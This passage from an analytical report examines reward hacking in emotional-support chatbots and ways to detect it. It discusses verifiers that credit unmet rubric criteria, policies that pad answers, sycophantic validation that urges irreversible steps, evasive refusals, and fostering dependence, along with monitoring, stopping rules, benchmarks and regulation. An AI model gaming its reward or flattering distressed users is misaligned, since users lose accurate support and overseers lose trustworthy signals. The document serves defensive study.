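Participants liked Therabot and their symptoms improved, so pleasing people and helping them don't always conflict. But Therabot's developers trained it on examples of what experts would write and did not train it to maximise users' moods. The comparison with a waiting list shows that Therabot was better than waiting, which is the realistic alternative for many people, but it can't show which part of the experience helped. Participants might have improved because of the therapeutic exercises, because they expected to, or because someone had finally offered them help.

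The differences between these trials and the month-long ones may partly reflect what each compared. Kirk and colleagues compared a friendlier chatbot with a more reserved one, while the Therabot trial compared a chatbot with no treatment. It is possible that talking to a well-designed chatbot helps people with depression and that making it more charming adds no further benefit.

### When comfort is the benefit

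People may have been right to like the friendlier models even though the models had no effect on their health. The OECD's definition of wellbeing includes how someone feels at a given time. If talking to a model makes a widower feel less lonely for an hour every night, he benefits even if his PHQ-9 score is the same a month later, as long as the conversation doesn't replace something that would have done him more good, such as sleep or a call to his daughter.

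Validation can also be the most accurate reply. Suppose someone's father has died after a long illness, and they are ashamed of feeling relieved. A reply that many people feel relief after years of caring for someone is true and kind. They have no decision to make, and a searching question about their relationship with their father could be cruel. Similarly, a person who blames herself for being harassed needs to hear that it was not her fault.

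These cases differ from the resignation letter in what the chatbot endorses. A chatbot can tell the woman that public criticism is humiliating without knowing anything more about her job. If it tells her to trust her instincts and resign, it endorses a conclusion about her manager that it cannot check, because it has only her account, and resigning is hard to reverse. An emotion score does not distinguish between the two kinds of validation if both improve her mood.

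People may also want comfort from a chatbot for reasons that a developer should respect. In the Reddit discussions that Huang and colleagues studied, users valued being able to talk to a chatbot at any time, without being judged or burdening a friend. Some used it to rehearse difficult conversations. Without the chatbot, they would often have kept the problem to themselves.

### How far people's preferences can be trusted

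In two further experiments, Shi and colleagues examined the source of these preferences. Participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. They were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and both the AI and the human listeners were told to be supportive. The analysis covered 944 people.

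People who had wanted the AI and got it rated the conversation clearly higher than people who talked to a human did. People who had wanted a human but got the AI rated it no higher for empathy and enjoyment than human listeners were rated. They were somewhat more satisfied, however, so the paper's title slightly overstates the case. A language model graded the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted an AI.

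So people's ratings depended partly on what they had hoped for. A developer who trains on approval will mostly get ratings from people who chose to use the chatbot, and they rate it most generously. But the same replies may well be better for these people than for others if they feel more at ease with a chatbot because it can't gossip or think less of them.

After talking to the AI, 70% of people said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that contact with AI makes people more likely to choose it again.

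The group sizes implied by the study's statistical tests suggest that most of the difference between the groups comes from people who talked to a stranger and found it better than they had feared. About 68% of the people assigned to the AI had chosen it beforehand, and that share hardly changed afterwards. Among those assigned to a human, the share choosing the AI fell from about 62% to 46%. The comparison is approximate because the two questions were not worded identically, but it fits another finding that participants found their human listeners much less judgemental than they had expected.

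A preference that changes in this way can be a sign of learning. People had inaccurate expectations of both kinds of listener and corrected some of them. The change is more worrying when the reply distorts the person's judgement, as when flattery convinces someone that she needs no other advice. A single rating can't distinguish these cases, because in both the user is pleased and intends to return.

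### Who can say that a pleasing reply did not help

The user is the best judge of whether a reply comforted her, and she usually knows far more about her situation than anyone who reads the transcript. It is harder for her to judge whether the advice was impartial. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants given the sycophantic model described their model as objective or fair about as often as those given the critical one. Each participant saw replies from only one model, so they could not compare the two.

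Researchers can detect effects that users can't, but they have to decide what counts as a good outcome. Cheng and colleagues treat a willingness to apologise and to change as desirable, and in most quarrels between friends it probably is. But someone who always takes the blame in a controlling relationship might be better off less willing to do either. This objection applies less to the WHO-5 and the PHQ-9, because few people want to sleep badly or lose interest in everything. However, they don't measure much of what people seek from a conversation, such as feeling understood.

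The user's own later judgement avoids some of these problems. A month after her conversation, the woman with the resignation letter knows whether she sent it, what happened next, and whether she is glad. If she also learns what the chatbot left out, she can say whether she would have wanted to hear it. Her answer will be imperfect too, because people defend decisions they can no longer change, and a flattering chatbot may have shaped how she remembers the quarrel. Asking her still takes her preferences seriously, without treating the rating she gave that night as final. Where her judgement and a symptom scale disagree, neither should automatically override the other.

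### What carries over to models trained on emotion scores

None of these trials tested a model trained on a simulated user's mood or an empathy identifier, so they don't show that RLVER or Echo-N1 harms people. Kirk and colleagues altered a finished model with a steering vector, and Cheng and colleagues gave one written instructions. The MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT, and Therabot learned from expert examples.

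The results of Kirk and colleagues' trial bear on whether a better emotion score would be enough. If a simulated user reported exactly the mood that the trial's participants reported after each conversation, the relationship-seeking model would earn about 0.025 more reward on RLVER's scale than the relationship-avoiding one. Training would tend to favour the relationship-seeking style, as it should if mood is the goal. But in the trial, that style brought no detectable gain in emotional health after a month and made people more attached to the AI.

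The size of the effect on people in distress is harder to predict. People with depression have more room to improve than the average participant in these month-long trials, so a comforting policy might help them more. They may also depend more on what the chatbot tells them. No trial has compared the particular mix of praise, empathy and occasional advice in RLVER's policy with anything else.

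## Safeguards and how well they work

Developers can guard against reward hacking when they design the reward and the simulated users, when they test the trained model, and after release. Researchers have measured the reward safeguards in the most detail, but mostly on medical and scientific questions. Many of the remedies for emotional support are still proposals.

### Checking a judge against stronger judges

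A weak judge is the easiest fault to measure, because researchers can compare its verdicts with those of better judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, ICML 2026) makes this comparison for training with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a good answer to one prompt. A language model called the verifier marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight.

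The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same small model as in RLVER, on medical and science questions. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores did not count towards the reward, then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

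Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met. They counted how many of these judgments all three panel members rejected, giving more weight to the more important criteria.

| | GPT-4o-mini as verifier | GPT-OSS-120B as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
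| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. This divergence is better evidence of hacking than the rejection rate alone. Once a policy stops improving, most new credits come from the verifier's random mistakes, so the rejection rate can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting anything.

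The same divergence appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. The researchers note that the strong verifier costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak ones.

The verifiers made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They accepted answers that met only some parts of a criterion, gave credit for points an answer had only implied, and accepted related points in place of the required ones. In emotional support, a verifier might similarly give full marks for "acknowledges the humiliation and asks what happened" to a reply that only acknowledges the humiliation.

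Both verifiers made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the mistakes come from rubric checking itself and not from any one model. But OpenAI made both verifiers and the model that described the mistakes before the researchers grouped them, so verifiers from other companies might fail differently.

### Several judges in the reward

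Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel only for evaluation. A developer could also train on the combined verdict of several judges, so that a policy gains little from exploiting any one of them. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists ensembles of reward models among the common ways to reduce overoptimisation.

Suppose each of three judges wrongly passes 10% of the replies that should fail a criterion. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will wrongly pass about 2.8% of such replies, and all three will wrongly pass about 0.1%. If the same replies mislead all three, the panel will still wrongly pass 10%. Models from different companies learn from overlapping text, and many have been trained to be agreeable, so they may all overrate warm reassurance, which is the error that matters most here.

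A panel of judges also requires more computation. With 64 replies per prompt, as in *DeepSeekMath*, three judges must produce 192 verdicts per prompt. Requiring all three to agree makes the reward harder to exploit, but a good reply gets no reward if one judge wrongly rejects it.

### When the rubric leaves out the harm

Accurate judges don't help if their rubric omits what matters. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish this limitation of rubric design from verifier failure. To measure it, they had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong verifier against the model it started from. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

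On seven-point scales, the rubric-free judges rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. A stronger verifier reduced the overall decline but did not eliminate it. In a comparison of all four runs, the decline in medicine was 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it was 1.65 points with the weak verifier and 0.31 with the strong one.

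The rubrics' structure is a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the "contains" criteria to meeting 42.5%, while its rate on the other criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and included more false claims. The researchers did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would solve the problem, and they trained each version only once.

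Empathy rubrics probably have the same weakness. It is easy to list what a supportive reply should contain, such as an acknowledgement of feelings or encouragement, but much harder to list every way it might mislead someone.

### Penalties and limits

The obvious remedy is to add criteria against dishonesty and fostering dependence. An invented rubric for the woman with the resignation letter shows why the weights of these criteria matter. It gives 3 points for naming her feelings, 3 for saying that her reaction makes sense and 2 for encouragement. Two more criteria require that the reply not endorse claims it can't check or urge an irreversible step tonight. The table shows the reward when those two criteria are worth 1 point each and when they are worth 4.

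| Reply | Worth 1 point each | Worth 4 points each |
|---|---|---|
| Names her feelings, validates, praises her and urges her to resign | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Names her feelings and asks about the criticism | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| "I can't advise on that" | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If the penalty weights are low, the praising reply can still score highest despite the penalty. If they are high, the questioning reply scores highest, but a refusal now scores as well as the praise. A developer who adds penalties therefore also has to measure whether the policy becomes evasive. Penalties also require a judge that recognises the harm, and in Williams and colleagues' experiments, filters given that task let borderline encouragement through. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes targeted negative criteria as a next step, so their effect in that setting is unmeasured.

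Developers can also limit how much one score contributes to the reward. In Meta's experiment with heart emojis, a lower weight on hearts reduced the loss in helpfulness, but goodbyes remained much more common than before training. Limiting a score makes an exploit less rewarding but doesn't remove it, and the same was true of the reference answers and binary rewards in Echo-N1.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some rubric criteria at every training step, so the policy can't rely on satisfying the same list each time. *RubricArmor* repairs defects in the rubrics before training. Randomly dropping criteria can't fix a rubric that omits dependence, but repairing the rubric could if somebody notices the omission.

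### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping limits the harm from faults that remain in the reward. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the training reward was highest at or next to the last checkpoint (a saved version of the policy), so it was no use for deciding when to stop. The panel's score was useful for this, but it required running three expensive models at every check.

The researchers found a signal that takes less compute, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten replies to each prompt. They then calculate how probable the same replies are without the rubric in the instructions. If the average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted, the gap moves towards zero.

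The gap closely tracked the panel's score within each run, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. In every run, it reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. However, the panel applied the same rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end, even though the rubric-free judges preferred the starting model to the final policy. The gap can therefore be used to detect a weak verifier but not a bad rubric.

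To test such warning signals, researchers need to know when hacking really began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge and observe when the policy starts to exploit them. They also explore using an AI agent to look for this moment in training logs. A developer of emotional-support AI could similarly have the judge give extra points for "you're not alone" and check whether monitoring detects the problem before the phrase fills the model's replies. Missing the planted bias would be a clear warning that the monitoring is inadequate, though catching it wouldn't guarantee catching an unknown one.

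### Varied users and separate roles

Varied simulated users, such as the Reddit-based seekers, work well for testing because they expose weaknesses that cooperative ones miss. They are less proven as a source of reward. Training with RLVER's demanding user produced weaker models than training with its lenient one, so it seems worth trying a mix of users that becomes more demanding as the model improves. Heo and colleagues suggest matching the mix of profiles to a chatbot's intended users. They also note that their simulator covers only single conversations, so it misses effects that build up over repeated ones.

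A different problem arises when one model both plays the user and scores the chatbot, as in SAGE. If the model overrates an empty compliment, the simulated user also becomes more grateful, and that gratitude is part of the conversation when the model scores the next reply. Zhang and colleagues, the Echo-N1 team, argue that combining the two roles leaves SAGE open to collusion between them.

The paper's own test environment has three roles. The director is given the plot, the persona and the current scores, but doesn't take part in the conversation. It can retrieve one of the character's memories, introduce a new event or tell the actor to become more defensive. The actor plays the user and is given only the current situation, not the evaluation criteria. The judge scores each of the chatbot's replies.

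Before scoring a reply, the judge must list everything in it that moved the user forward or set them back, match each item to a description of typical behaviour, and assign it to a category. Fixed rules then convert the categories into numbers. This makes it easier to find out why a reply scored well and reduces the influence of the judge's general impression. However, the judge still has to interpret the evidence. The judge here is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave detailed reasons when it mistook incoherent praise for human writing.

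Separating the roles removes the direct link between an inflated score and a grateful reply, but the director still sees the scores and can change how the actor behaves. The models may also share biases. If the actor readily accepts reassurance and the judge counts reassurance as progress, they will make the same mistake even without exchanging information. To find out how much separation helps, researchers could run the same personas with combined and separate roles, then compare both sets of scores with ratings from people who had played those personas.

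### What EMPATH tests

Tests of the finished model can reveal reward hacking only if they measure something that training did not reward. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test in Chinese and English, is designed to distinguish substantive support from a display of warmth, partly by checking whether a chatbot affirms and challenges people at the right times. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom, a weakness that a single score for warmth would have hidden.

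*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) focuses on safety. One model, the auditor, plays people seeking support and changes its approach as the conversation develops. A judge from a different company's model family then reads the whole transcript and assigns up to 19 scores, each from 1 to 10. They include scores for crisis response, sycophancy, encouragement of delusions, excessive refusals and fostering dependence. The judge must quote evidence from the transcript, and the program rejects any score without it.

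In one test conversation, an older person mentions that their father beat them as a child, then changes the subject to the cost of medication. GPT-5.5 followed the change of subject and scored 9 for not bringing up the trauma again. DeepSeek V4 Pro later returned to the beatings uninvited, linked them to the person's current loneliness, and scored 4. Its reply was gentle and sounded therapeutic, so an empathy identifier might well have rated it highly.

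The study's most useful finding is that the scores depend on how the judge is told to grade. Under the ordinary instructions, the judge gave three leading models an average of 8.49. Chacón Sartori then had the same judge answer five yes-or-no questions for each metric, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one question about the person's safety. The average fell to 7.14, and 10 of the 19 metrics dropped by at least a point. The score for whether empathy was genuine or manipulative fell from 6.3 to 3.3. Claude Opus 4.7 also replaced GPT-5.5 at the top of the ranking.

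A second judge from another company gave scores within one point of the first judge's 93% of the time. This agreement is less meaningful because the first judge's scores were mostly between 8 and 10. The correlation of 0.84 is stronger evidence that the two judges responded to the same differences, but it doesn't show that their scores were right.

A single test conversation can miss a serious failure or make a rare one look typical. Over five identical runs, Claude Opus 4.7's score for providing crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10, although Claude was the most consistent of the three models overall. GPT-5.5 scored 6 for detecting a crisis in the first test but averaged 9.4 in the repeats. Its score for genuine empathy stayed low, averaging 5.2.

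Two psychologists also compared pairs of conversations from two support systems without knowing which system produced which conversation. An EMPATH judge agreed with one psychologist in 76% of 21 comparisons and with the other in 60% of 15. The psychologists agreed with each other in 47% of 17. Chacón Sartori concludes that the judge met the usual standard of agreeing with experts at least as well as they agree with each other. That standard is very low when the experts agree no more often than they would by chance. Chacón Sartori works for MindSurf, which developed one of the two systems.

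EMPATH has not yet shown that its scores predict safer outcomes. All the reported conversations were in Mexican Spanish, and the main comparison used one conversation per metric for each model. EMPATH is useful for finding possible failures, which developers then have to confirm with more runs and with people.

### Developers' tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI has begun to test its own models for encouraging dependence. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update raised the share of replies that followed the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT from 50.7% to 97.6%. In conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6%.

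These are large improvements on difficult cases. OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so it warns that the failure rates don't represent ordinary use. This selection also favours the new model, because the test includes the old models' known weaknesses but not any new ones the update may have introduced. Language models graded whether each reply followed OpenAI's policy, not whether anyone became less dependent.

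A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance among six categories of tests for users under 18, and the company reports better results than for its previous model in all six. It also says that its models should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. A grader can check for definite violations of this rule, but it is less useful against a model that makes no appeals for loyalty yet reassures people so reliably that they stop turning to anyone else.

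### A protocol for detecting reward hacking

A developer could combine these methods. Before training, they would set aside a judge and a simulator from model families that the reward doesn't use. They would also write down which groups of users to report separately, such as people who are reluctant to talk, people with mistaken beliefs, and people who already depend heavily on the chatbot. A high average could otherwise hide harm to a few users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

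During training, the developer would save checkpoints at regular intervals and run several conversations per scenario with each one. *Rubric Dropout* checks the model every 20 steps on scenarios unlike those in training, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It tracks the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. The developer should also have a judge not used in training compare the checkpoint's replies with the starting model's, without seeing the rubric, to detect anything the rubric omits.

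The stopping rule could end training when a held-out score has been below its previous best for two checks in a row, either on average or for any group. An invented run shows how this would work.

| Step | Training reward | Held-out score, average | Held-out score, worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 300 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
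| 400 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The developer stops training at step 400 because the worst-served group has scored below its best at two checks, and returns to the checkpoint from step 200. If the developer had tracked only the average, training would have continued for at least another 100 steps. Requiring two low checks prevents one noisy result from ending a good run, but it also means some unnecessary training.

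Using a held-out judge to choose the best of many checkpoints is a mild form of optimisation against that judge. The chosen checkpoint's score will be somewhat too high, just as the top score among 16 replies tends to overstate how good that reply is. The final comparison should therefore use another evaluator that nobody has used to make decisions.

That evaluator should be human. Volunteers and clinicians could compare the starting model with the chosen checkpoint without knowing which is which. Clinicians should also screen the replies before anyone in distress receives them. The developer would then randomly assign consenting users to one of the two models and give them the WHO-5 wellbeing and PHQ-9 depression questionnaires at the start and after four weeks. Staff would watch for signs of danger throughout. The developer would also ask users whether they had acted on the chatbot's advice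 and were glad of it.

If the trained model gets higher rewards and simulated mood scores but lower blind ratings or wellbeing, that is good evidence of hacking. If people prefer the trained model but are no better off after four weeks, the reward may have measured approval accurately but not wellbeing. A trial that is too small could miss a real benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual significance level, the trial needs about 390 people in each group, or about 1,570 for a difference of 0.1.

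Running a trial of this size for every update is impractical, so the developer would still have to rely on the automated checks for small changes. These checks are much more useful after at least one trial, because the developer can then see which held-out scores predicted how people fared.

### Monitoring and routes to human help

After release, developers can look for problems that no simulation included, but they first have to decide what counts as a problem. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) defines emotional reliance as the extent to which someone turns to an AI for emotional support and regulation, and doesn't treat it as harmful in itself. It becomes overreliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy. Counting messages isn't enough to detect this, since a widower who chats for an hour every evening may also see his friends every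 week.

Heightened emotional attachment to a chatbot is rare enough to make detection difficult. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of it towards ChatGPT in a given week. Among 100,000 users, that is 150 people. A detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly, so nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong.

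The response to a flag should therefore be harmless if the flag is a mistake. Asking how someone is doing or suggesting they talk to a friend is safer in that case than locking their account. OpenAI encourages teenagers to take a break after long sessions with ChatGPT, gives parents some controls, and trains its models to direct struggling teenagers to parents, teachers, counsellors or other people they trust.

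Referrals to professional help can be as formulaic as praise. *EMPATH* describes one such failure, repeating the same emergency number to someone who has already declined to call it. A policy rewarded for mentioning professional help could learn to add a helpline to every sad conversation, much as Meta's policy learned to say goodbye. It would be better to measure whether people reached someone who could help, but that requires their consent and cooperation from the services they contact.

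Some companies restrict access. Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, banned open-ended chat for under-18s in late 2025, according to *CompanionBench*. A ban removes the risk from a badly trained model for the users it blocks, but it also removes any comfort they got from the chats.

### Legal duties

China has the most direct rules on emotional dependence among those considered here. Its Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. Article 2 covers services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication in continuing emotional interaction, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. Just Security reports exemptions for ordinary customer service and question-answering tools. A general assistant that people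 also use for comfort may therefore be hard to classify.

China's rules on anthropomorphic AI services are an attempt to curb emotional dependency on companion bots, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). Providers must detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis and limit excessive use. Article 10 imposes a design requirement on providers (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*), and Article 19 requires a convenient way to leave the service (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*).

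The duty to limit excessive use conflicts with rewarding a model for longer chats or daily visits. A provider could try to comply by adding a timer while still training on engagement, but the model would then learn to make the permitted time as compelling as possible. Regulators would have to examine the reward as well as the app to notice this. The duty to detect distress may also lead a provider that fears penalties to raise far too many false alarms.

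California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, has been in force since January 2026 and is narrower. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), by a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, compares the laws of California and New York with a draft of the Chinese measures. On its account, the American laws let users decide how close to become to an AI, and intervene only to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide and self-harm. China's approach treats users as vulnerable in these relationships and tries to build social values into the design. If that reading is right, California's law would protect the woman with the resignation letter if she wrote about killing herself, but would leave her nightly reliance on the chatbot to her own judgement.
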